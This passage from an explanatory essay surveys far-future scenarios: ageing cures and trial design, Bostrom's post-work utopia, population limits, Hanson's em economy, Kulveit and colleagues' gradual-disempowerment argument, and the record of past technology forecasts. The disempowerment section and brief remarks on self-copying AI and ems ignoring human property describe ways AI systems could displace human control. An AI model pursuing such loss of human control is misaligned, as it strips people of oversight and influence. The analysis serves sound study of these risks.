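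A much stronger treatment would need a much shorter trial. About 50 of every 1,000 untreated 80-year-olds would die within a year. If a true cure for ageing gave 80-year-olds the same risk of death as young adults, probably no more than one or two of every 1,000 treated people would die in that time. Late harms would still take years to appear, and the most obvious concern is cancer caused by reprogramming.

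A first treatment might add 20 years, during which researchers could develop a better one, so no one would have to prove that a treatment lasts for 1,400 years. If medicine kept adding more than a year of remaining life each year, a patient could live indefinitely, provided every later treatment arrived in time. Supporters call this longevity escape velocity.

Bostrom expects clinical trials and worldwide distribution to delay the benefits of AI systems slightly below AGI, but his simple model assumes no delay after superintelligence. If treatments took 20 years to reach people, then at the constant risk of death he assumes, about 39 per cent of those alive at the launch would die before receiving them. The 97 per cent limit would fall only to 95 per cent, because the survivors would still gain so much.

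Researchers could shorten trials by measuring a biomarker, a sign in the body that predicts later health, instead of counting deaths. Blood pressure works well as a biomarker for some heart drugs. But a drug can improve a biomarker and still harm patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which predict sudden death. A trial then found that the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate.

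Epigenetic clocks have the same weakness. They predict death fairly well in people who have had no treatment, but a drug might lower a clock's reading without affecting whatever kills people. The clocks also disagree. In a two-year trial of eating about 12 per cent fewer calories, one clock showed ageing slowing by 2 to 3 per cent, while others showed no significant change. Researchers need trials that record both clock readings and deaths to find out which clock to trust, so the first trials can't be quick.

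A superintelligence might avoid some of the slow trials by simulating the body, though Genewein and colleagues doubt that simulations of whole organisms would be accurate enough to replace experiments. Even a good simulation would need checking against real patients before doctors could rely on it to predict effects that take decades to appear. Simulations could still be used to reject bad treatments early, so that fewer trials failed.

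## Life when human work is no longer needed

People who stopped ageing might live for centuries when their work is no longer needed. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what they would do with the time. He assumes that superintelligence arrives safely and people use it well. Machines would then do every practical task better than people, a condition he calls "post-instrumental". In a "plastic" world, people could also reshape their bodies, moods and desires at will.

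### The problem of purpose

Bostrom regards the loss of paid work as the smaller problem. He thinks a culture of leisure could solve it by teaching people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. In *The path to utopia* (2024), an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, he recalls that the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people would become four to eight times richer and hardly need to work. Bostrom estimates that people now work only perhaps 25 per cent less, because they have mostly chosen to consume more. In a post-instrumental world they wouldn't have that choice, since nobody would pay for their labour.

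Unpaid effort would become pointless too, which is the deeper problem. Tiny robots could keep people's muscles fit during sleep, without exercise, and brain editing could give people new knowledge without study. If an AI nanny could raise children better than any parent, parents who insisted on raising their children themselves would do them some harm.

These examples depend on very different technologies. Editing knowledge into a brain would require changing the right connections among billions of neurons, which researchers can't yet map. An AI that gives better advice than a friend needs no such breakthrough, so part of the problem could arise long before technological maturity.

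### Bostrom's answers

The Independent reports that Bostrom offers "five rings of defence" against futility. The simplest is pleasure, which he thinks philosophers dismiss too easily. He then adds what he calls experience texture, meaning pleasure that comes with rich mental content, such as enjoying the beauty of a landscape or understanding a scientific truth.

People could also do things that are worth doing for their own sake. Bostrom's example is drinking a cup of tea, which may be as good on someone's 200th birthday as it was a century earlier. For those who want a challenge, he proposes artificial purpose, in which people choose a goal and restrict how they may reach it. Golfers already do this when they set out to get the ball into the hole with a club, though they could carry it there.

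The last ring consists of social and cultural ties. If someone's grandmother wanted her own descendants to remember her, a machine could not do the remembering for them. Nor could a machine replace the giver in making a handmade gift, because the gift's value depends on who made it.

*Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes some of these solutions as artificial. For example, one person could promise to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest. The friend would then have a reason to climb, but only because the two had arranged it. The reviewer also doubts that sport would survive. A weightlifting contest would have little suspense if a computer could predict from people's genes and training exactly how much they would lift in a year.

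This objection is weaker for ball games, where chaos would keep any computer from predicting every bounce. Chess also suggests that people can enjoy an activity that machines do better. According to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work*, interest in chess has grown since Deep Blue beat the world champion.

Some philosophers think a meaningful life requires more than enjoyment. Thaddeus Metz's theory requires people to produce something of value, which they couldn't do in a post-instrumental world, where human effort has no practical use. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. In a review of Bostrom's book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend this view against its rivals or explain how to weigh lost meaning against extra pleasure. This is a serious gap, because readers must weigh the two to judge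 whether such a life would be better than a good life now.

### Goods that stay scarce

Even unlimited production can't give everyone a high rank. In the interview with Clearer Thinking, Bostrom imagines two billionaires who each want the world's longest yacht. If one has a 200-metre yacht, the other builds a 210-metre one, and the first must then lengthen theirs. The economist Fred Hirsch argued in the 1970s that people spend more of their income on such positional goods as they get richer.

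Bostrom points out that some of this competition is a failure of coordination. If both billionaires agreed to stop building, they would keep the same ranks and save their money. But each would gain by secretly breaking the agreement, so they would need a way to enforce it.

In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel adds control over other people to the list of scarce goods, because two people who want opposite things from each other can't both get their way. He thinks Bostrom discusses these limits but underestimates how much they would keep the world from being "solved".

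### Population against the speed of light

Wealth per person also depends on the size of the population. In a blog post for The Times of Israel, Daniel Smith describes Bostrom's worry that luxury for everyone would make the population grow until the luxury ran out. Settling space would postpone this for a surprisingly short time.

Suppose the population doubles every *D* years while settlers travel outwards at the speed of light. After *t* years they have reached a sphere with a radius of *t* light years, and its volume is proportional to *t*³. The two growth rates per year are

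population: (ln 2)/*D*

territory: 3/*t*

Because the growth rate of territory keeps falling while that of population stays constant, population grows faster than territory once *t* exceeds 3*D*/ln 2, or about 4.3 doubling times. If the population doubles every 30 years, close to the fastest growth the world has seen, this happens after 130 years.

The table starts with 8 billion people and assumes 0.004 stars per cubic light year, roughly the density near the Sun.

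| Years from now | Population | Stars within reach | People per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 160 billion | 37,000 | 4.4 million |
| 300 | 8 trillion | 450,000 | 18 million |
| 500 | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 2.1 million | 400 million |
| 700 | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 5.7 million | 15 billion |
| 1,000 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million | 5 trillion |

The population would reach ten billion people per star after about 680 years. Bostrom's figures for computing power would allow 10²⁵ emulated minds per star, a million billion times as many, but the population would reach even that density after about 2,300 years. The true dates would be somewhat earlier, because stars are sparser above and below the disc of the Milky Way.

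If population doubled every 30 years, there would be ten billion people for each of the affectable universe's 10²¹ stars after only 70 doublings, or 2,100 years. Even light would cross only about a fiftieth of the Milky Way in that time. Slower growth would only delay the point at which population outpaces territory. At 0.01 per cent a year, that would begin after 30,000 years.

A real population would run out of resources before it reached the last of these figures. Birth rates have also fallen in most countries, and the world's population now grows by less than 1 per cent a year. Schwitzgebel suspects this slowdown is temporary. If one person in a million belonged to a group that doubled every 30 years while the rest of the population stayed constant, that group would be as large as the rest of humanity after 20 doublings, or 600 years.

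His argument works only if children inherit their parents' preference for large families, and human children often don't. It is stronger for AI systems, which might copy themselves exactly and make their copies keep the same design.

A government could prevent such growth if it could limit reproduction everywhere. Schwitzgebel expects any future without reproductive competition to be unstable, because a single fast-growing lineage is enough to restart the competition. He doesn't show that a superintelligent government would fail to stop that lineage. He notes that evolution often rewards cooperation, so competition need not be violent, and that competition would at least give people something difficult and important to do.

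### Hanson's economy of copies

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a crowded future in detail. Its workers are emulations of human brains, or "ems", and the book assumes that people learn to make them before they can build equally capable AI in other ways. Its main premise is that a trained worker is cheap to copy. If an em earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by running another copy. Each additional copy pushes wages down, until they barely cover the em's computer hardware and energy.

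Under the standard output formula used earlier for the industrial explosion, wages are proportional to *L*^(−1/3), where *L* is the number of workers and the amount of machinery is fixed. Suppose an em can earn $60,000 a year at first and costs $1,000 a year to run. Copying continues until wages fall to the running cost, a 60-fold drop that takes 60³, or 216,000, times as many workers. Total output and the machinery owners' income both rise 3,600-fold.

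Such an economy would be enormously rich, even though almost every worker would earn only enough to live on. Hanson expects biological humans to lose their jobs but live well if they own enough shares or land. He also doubts that ems would be miserable, because most would be copies of a few hundred unusually productive people, and comfortable virtual surroundings would cost little.

Hanson assumes that power is spread among many competing owners, that courts still protect human property, and that nobody can enforce a limit on copying. If a government could cap the number of copies, wages would stay above the cost of running an em. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) complained that the book's reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous", even if readers accept that emulation is possible. The wage argument is standard economics, but it doesn't show that the political conditions would last.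 The ems would greatly outnumber humans and do nearly all the work, so they might stop respecting human property.

The argument also applies without emulation, because companies could copy a capable AI system in the same way, which would lower wages for any human work it could replace.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of civilisation without any AI system plotting against them. They say that companies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well today partly because they need people. In the United States, pay for labour equals about 60 per cent of output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent. If AI replaced the workers, most households would lose their main income, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

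States would need people less as well. Today a government depends on citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials, so it can't ignore them completely. Kulveit and colleagues compare these future states to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments are often less accountable to the public. Automated police would also remove the chance that officers refuse an order to shoot protesters.

Culture has had a similar safeguard. Ideas that destroyed the communities holding them tended to disappear, because they needed people to spread them. AI systems could keep spreading a harmful ideology without human believers.

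Competition drives all of these changes. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a country might fear falling behind its rivals. Attempts to help in one area could increase dependence in another. For example, if the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money, but they would depend on the state, which could threaten to take it away.

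Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. If the economy grew a thousandfold while people's share of it fell to 1 per cent, they would be ten times richer but would have little influence over what most of the economy did. This disempowerment would be relative. It would become absolute if AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until people couldn't afford necessities. Warning signs might come late. In a simplified model the paper presents, wages rise while machines can do only some tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything.

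Oil states provide some evidence about what happens when a government depends less on its people's work, but they don't settle the question. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which shows that good institutions can survive a large income that doesn't come from labour. However, the Norwegian state still needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state needed none of them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions a different premise, that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence.

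In this argument, nobody in particular has to hold power. Power passes to whichever companies and states give AI the most authority, and their nominal leaders become less able to direct them. Enforceable agreements between governments could slow the process. But Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, and that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough.

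### A small target

People could avoid both poverty and disempowerment and still miss most of what the future could offer. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They set the value of extinction at zero and call a future a "eutopia" if it has at least 90 per cent of the best feasible future's value, or "mostly-great" if it has at least 50 per cent.

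"No Easy Eutopia" considers a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with a restored natural world and almost no suffering. It argues that even this future could contain a disastrous moral mistake without anyone living there feeling that something was missing. The inhabitants might wrongly own digital minds as property, or stay in one solar system when they could have filled galaxies with good lives.

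One model calculates a future's value by multiplying several independent factors, each scored from 0 to 1. With five factors, a future that scores 0.9 on four and 0.1 on the fifth averages 0.74 but has a value of only 0.07. If all five scores are random, the expected value is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03, while a future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of about 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach half the 99.9th-percentile value.

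The result relies heavily on the five scores being independent. If a society's wisdom tended to raise or lower them all together, the scores might be equal. The chance of reaching half the top value would then be about 13 per cent, still a minority of futures but more than eight times the share when the scores are independent.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Someone could reply that value has an upper limit, which a common-sense utopia nearly reaches. But if goods and harms have separate limits of similar size, harm on the scale of one solar system could cancel much of the good in a civilisation of 10²¹ stars.

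On this measure, a future can score low even if life in it is good, because it could have been far better. If a common-sense utopia scores below 0.5, a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction is better than having that utopia for certain. Many people would reject this conclusion. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that it seems strange, but they think views that avoid it have worse problems.

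Even if few possible futures are mostly great, people are more likely to reach one if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares this to flight, since very few arrangements of metal can fly but engineers have built many aeroplanes. Some readers of its drafts thought that even a dictator with superintelligent advisers would discover what is good and pursue it. The essay argues that people who start with different values may move further apart as they reflect, and may not want to pursue what is good even if they discover it. It presents compromise between groups as the most likely route to a mostly-great future. MacAskill now estimates that, if humanity survives, the future will on average achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its possible value.

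The distribution of power matters even if everyone in charge means well. A single ruler with mistaken values could lose nearly everything of value, while several groups could trade, each getting more of what it cares about most. Trade works only if their goals are compatible and no group can overrule the others.

### Whether anyone would still want these things

In Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, Ginevra Davis calls it a fantasy that humans with their present biology and desires would rule a solved universe. She argues that anyone who lived to see such a world would change and would want to, and that most of its inhabitants might not be human. If so, it may make little sense to ask how humans as they are now would spend their days there.

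The objection is strong against *Deep Utopia* as a forecast, because human values have changed greatly within a few centuries, even without brain editing. But Bostrom compares his thought experiment to a particle accelerator, which creates extreme conditions to reveal what things are made of. Imagining a life without necessity can help people see whether they value work for itself or only for its results. People with roughly present-day desires may also make the early decisions about superintelligence, so those desires could shape what comes later.

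People in a plastic world could delete their wish for purpose, which would end their distress but might not make them better off. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that future people could engineer themselves to be satisfied with mediocre lives. A person altered to enjoy a prison cell would be satisfied too, so choosing which desires to keep requires some standard other than satisfaction.

The rival accounts rely less on human tastes. Schwitzgebel assumes only that beings reproduce at different rates and pass on the traits responsible. Hanson starts with human desires because ems are copies of humans, but he expects competition to favour ems who like to work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions may stop serving people, and they can do so without predicting what AI systems will want. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for minds quite unlike ours, but they assume that some futures really are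 better than others, whoever lives in them.

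## How earlier forecasts of far-off technology turned out

People have forecast distant technology for more than a century, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check. Their accuracy gives a rough idea of how much to trust today's claims about swarms, assemblers and the end of ageing.

### One hundred innovations by 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist and futurist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (an absurd one). About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which he counted as accurate. A rating of 3 meant that the innovation might still happen, so a forecast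 that was merely late would normally not be counted as accurate.

About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were accurate, compared with fewer than half in every other field. The forecasts the panel rated highest included cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers. It gave its lowest ratings to human hibernation for months or years, the use of nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap missile defence. This is some reason to trust forecasts about computing more than forecasts about medicine or manufacturing, though the evidence comes from a single list.

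Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind their list of 100 forecasts. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true. He cites as evidence a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they rated as even bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83 per cent, so they must have given the first 100 a higher probability than that.

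The Brier score measures the cost of such confidence. It is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave all 100 innovations a 90 per cent chance would have scored 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9², or 0.45. Giving each an even chance would have scored 0.25.

### Kurzweil's dates

In 1999 Ray Kurzweil, whose extrapolations put the singularity around 2045, published forecasts for 2009 and 2019. He has claimed 102 correct predictions out of 108 and, on another count, 127 out of 147. *Assessing Kurzweil*, which collects outside ratings of the forecasts for 2009, puts his accuracy below 50 per cent.

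Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 34 volunteers rated 105 statements, though not everyone rated every statement. Of the individual ratings, 12 per cent were "true", 12 per cent "weakly true", 10 per cent "undecided", 15 per cent "weakly false" and 52 per cent "false". Only 8 of the 105 statements had an average rating better than "weakly true". This measure is close to Albright's test, so Kurzweil's comparable hit rate is about 8 per cent, although the two panels used differently worded scales.

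The volunteers unanimously rejected five predictions, all about virtual reality, such as a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. They gave their highest accuracy rating to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue. Some of the other predictions may be wrong only about timing. If Kurzweil is right about what will happen but expects it to take half as long as it does, most of his forecasts for 2019 should be true by 2039.

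He has pushed back his forecasts on ageing. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this around 2029, so over 15 years the predicted date had moved about 18 years later.

### Three science fiction writers

A study of well-known forecasters may favour people who became famous because they were right. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, tried to avoid this by choosing Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories. He asked a small research firm, Arb Research, to score predictions from their nonfiction. The firm searched 475 files, about a third of that nonfiction. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, describes the results as not great, but not terrible either.

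The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out ambiguous | Share right, counting ambiguous as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

On the predictions Arb considered hardest, Clarke got 14 of 24 right, Asimov 10 of 21 and Heinlein 1 of 17. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would read documents on their telephone screens, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

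Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy and had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. He thinks modern forecasts about AI deserve more trust than the three writers' casual guesses, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them and state their uncertainty as probabilities. Giving probabilities likely helps, but it is less clear that the extra work does. *The Year 2000* drew on five years of research at the Hudson Institute, yet its hit rate was about the same as Asimov's and Clarke's.

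### Problems with the scores

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reports that many old forecasts are too vague to judge, and that scorers often can't find the facts they need. For example, Arb counted as right the prediction that society "may well" make full use of the computer's ability to foster creativity, which could hardly have turned out false. Most of the writers' predictions had no date, so Arb usually gave each one the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions.

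A forecaster's measured accuracy also depends on who scores the forecasts. Kurzweil counted 127 of 147 of his predictions as correct (86 per cent), but a critic who read a published list of his predictions strictly accepted only 4 of 59 (7 per cent). Ratings by volunteers fall between the two.

Even with perfect scoring, a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the forecasts were. Heinlein correctly predicted that nobody would invent time travel, but nearly everyone else expected the same. Muehlhauser notes that no one asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought Kahn and Wiener's innovations were, so there is nothing to compare their 45 per cent hit rate with. He adds in his 2019 article for Open Philanthropy that very few studies allow confident conclusions about what makes a forecast accurate.

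The studies are still good evidence that thoughtful people get some long-range predictions right and are often overconfident. They don't give a probability for a Dyson swarm, which is much further from present technology than anything the panels confirmed.

### Rockets and assemblers

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts predictions by type before judging them. A *timeline* gives a date, while a *plan* claims only that a certain method will work if tried. Two forecasts based on physics show that evidence for a plan may not be evidence for a timeline.

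In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the rocket equation and argued that a rocket burning hydrogen and oxygen could leave the Earth. Sputnik reached orbit 54 years later. Tsiolkovsky was right about the physics, but he couldn't use the equation to predict when spaceflight would happen. In a speech in the 1930s, he said he had long believed that a journey to Mars was centuries away but had become more hopeful, and he told his listeners that many of them would see the first flight beyond the atmosphere. He also planned large settlements throughout the solar system, which nobody has built.

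In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler suggested that assemblers, machines that build with individual molecules, might arrive in about thirty years. Forty years later nobody has one, although experimenters can now place carbon atoms two at a time. Drexler published his detailed engineering work six years after the book, so he can't have based the date on that work.

A dated forecast needs more to go right than a claim of possibility does:

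P(built by the date) = P(possible) × P(someone makes a serious attempt) × P(the attempt succeeds in time)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Someone who is 80 per cent sure that assemblers are possible, gives a 50 per cent chance to a serious attempt and a 40 per cent chance to its success within thirty years should give the dated forecast only 16 per cent.

A missed date is stronger evidence that a technology is impossible when the date was more reliable. Suppose someone in 1986 thought it equally likely that assemblers were possible or impossible. If there was a 70 per cent chance that assemblers would take more than forty years to arrive even if they were possible, their absence after forty years should lower the probability that they are possible from 50 to 41 per cent. If that chance was only 10 per cent, because Drexler's date was very reliable, the probability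 should fall to 9 per cent. Drexler's date had little support, so the fact that it was missed is weak evidence against his physics.

### Why assemblers are late

Some supporters of nanotechnology blame the lack of progress towards assemblers on a lack of money and political will. Drexler initially assumed that at least one government could run a project like Apollo or the Manhattan Project, but no government ran one for assemblers. The United States began a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, but most of its money went to materials, electronics and other research not directed at assemblers. The engineer J. Storrs Hall argues in *Where Is My Flying Car?* that established scientists redirected the funding towards their own work.

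Others think the task is much harder than Drexler expected. For example, even in a vacuum so good that a gas molecule strikes a given spot less than once a week, about 1 per cent of a highly reactive surface can be dirty in under two hours. Public money also doesn't guarantee success on schedule. Governments have paid for fusion research since the 1950s, and fusion power has missed many forecast dates, though its supporters say the funding was always too small.

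A third explanation is that partial success was worth too little. Armies used rockets for centuries before anyone could reach space, and Soviet engineers launched Sputnik on a rocket they had designed to carry a nuclear warhead. A microscope that places a few atoms has no comparable market. Private investors would have to wait perhaps 10 to 20 years for a product, and rivals could then use the first assemblers to make better ones. Computers had useful intermediate steps, which may help explain why Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about them were so accurate.

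These explanations are compatible, since a hard problem with no early products is also hard to fund. In the recent microscope work, the Ottawa company's large team got much further than Moriarty's small university group, which supports the funding explanation, but it did so decades after Drexler's book and with only a few reactions, which supports the difficulty explanation. A superintelligence might remove the shortage of skilled researchers, and an owner who wanted assemblers badly enough could pay for them without early profits, but the surfaces would be just as reactive.

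### What researchers and forecasters expect

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers about explosive progress. In 2022, it asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to estimate the chance that global technological improvement would then "dramatically increase", for example by a factor of ten. The median answer was 20 per cent within two years of that point and 80 per cent within thirty.

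In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Some of them rated an argument that if AI did nearly all research and development, progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. About 29 per cent of this group thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24 per cent gave it about an even chance, and 47 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

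The wording of questions can change such answers by decades. In the 2023 survey, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every *task* was 2047, but the median date by which machines could automate every *occupation* was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close together. The answers on explosive progress are probably just as sensitive to wording, and they predate the AI results of 2025 and 2026.

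Only about 15 per cent of the researchers contacted in 2023 replied, and people who already take AGI seriously may be more likely to answer questions about it. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini raise a similar problem with the earlier surveys that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence* (2014). They note that about 68 per cent of the respondents came mainly from conferences run by the surveys' creators.

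Professional forecasters have been more doubtful. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-range questions, gave a median probability of about 3 per cent that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in any year before 2100. Despite those records, they have underestimated AI. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

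### Curves that look the same at first

Fisher and Severini give an early example of an exponential forecast. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated the doubling of coal production and predicted in 1909 that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off along an S-curve, but expects a new and steeper one to replace it. Theodore Modis, a longtime critic whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that progress as a whole follows an S-curve and that we may be near its middle. In the usual S-curve, a quantity *N* with a ceiling *L* grows at the rate

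*r* × (1 − *N*/*L*)

where *r* is the growth rate at the start. At a tenth of the ceiling, growth is still 90 per cent as fast as at the start, so early data hardly show where the ceiling is. Modis's own forecast illustrates the difficulty. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population. In the United States it has since reached about 92 per cent.

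Fisher and Severini conclude that nobody can settle such disputes with data alone, because the answer depends on assumptions about history. They compare the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, the unsolved problems that hold up other work. Progress speeds up if innovations grow faster and stagnates if bottlenecks do. They cite the study by Bloom and colleagues, which suggests that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort must grow by 5.5 per cent a year to keep progress steady. Genewein and colleagues' reply that companies could quickly run more copies of an AI researcher applies here too.

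In their view, anyone who expects AGI soon must show that non-biological intelligence is possible, that long-run history is a good guide and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This is a fair demand of people who call a particular date inevitable. Most claims about technological maturity rest on much weaker assumptions, because slower growth only delays an outcome. If the energy efficiency of chips improved by only 10 per cent a year, it would still close the three-million-fold gap to the Landauer limit in about 160 years.

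### Salvation or normal technology

In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker attacks what he calls an ideology of technological salvation. He argues that it reduces every problem to a technical one, suits the business interests of the billionaires who promote it, and promises an escape from death and other human limits. He also says that growth can't continue forever and that Mars would be a terrible place to live. Arithmetic supports his point about growth. If energy use kept rising by 2.1 per cent a year, it would exceed the output of all 10²¹ stars in the affectable universe in about 3,800 years, and no one could reach most of those stars in that time.

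However, this refutes only endless growth. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm uses the output of one star, and Ord's estimate of the reachable galaxies already accounts for the speed of light. Becker's criticism of the billionaires' motives is a good reason to examine their claims closely, but it doesn't show whether those claims are physically possible. The harsh conditions on Mars bear more directly on whether people would choose to live there, but they matter much less for self-replicating machines or digital minds.

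In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, because inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them all take time. They call AI "normal" but still consider it important, comparing it to electricity. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, partly because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect safety rules and the need for reliability to slow AI in a similar way, and they think people can keep control of it.

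The history of electricity supports Narayanan and Kapoor as long as AI has to enter existing organisations. It is a weaker guide to an automated industry that builds its own factories and has no staff to retrain. Such an industry would still need land, permits and time to build, and people would have to let it start. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. This prediction can be checked against later results.

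Fisher and Severini are more worried about the effects of believing that AGI is inevitable. A government or company that is certain AGI is coming has a strong reason to build it before its rivals do, and its rivals have the same reason. If enough powerful competitors act on this belief, they may make it come true. Drexler's 1986 forecast attracted far less money than today's AI forecasts have, so its failure is a poor guide to how soon AGI will arrive. The race also depends on how confident the competitors are, and Fisher and Severini argue that governments have more freedom to decide how AI develops if they recognise how uncertain the forecasts are.
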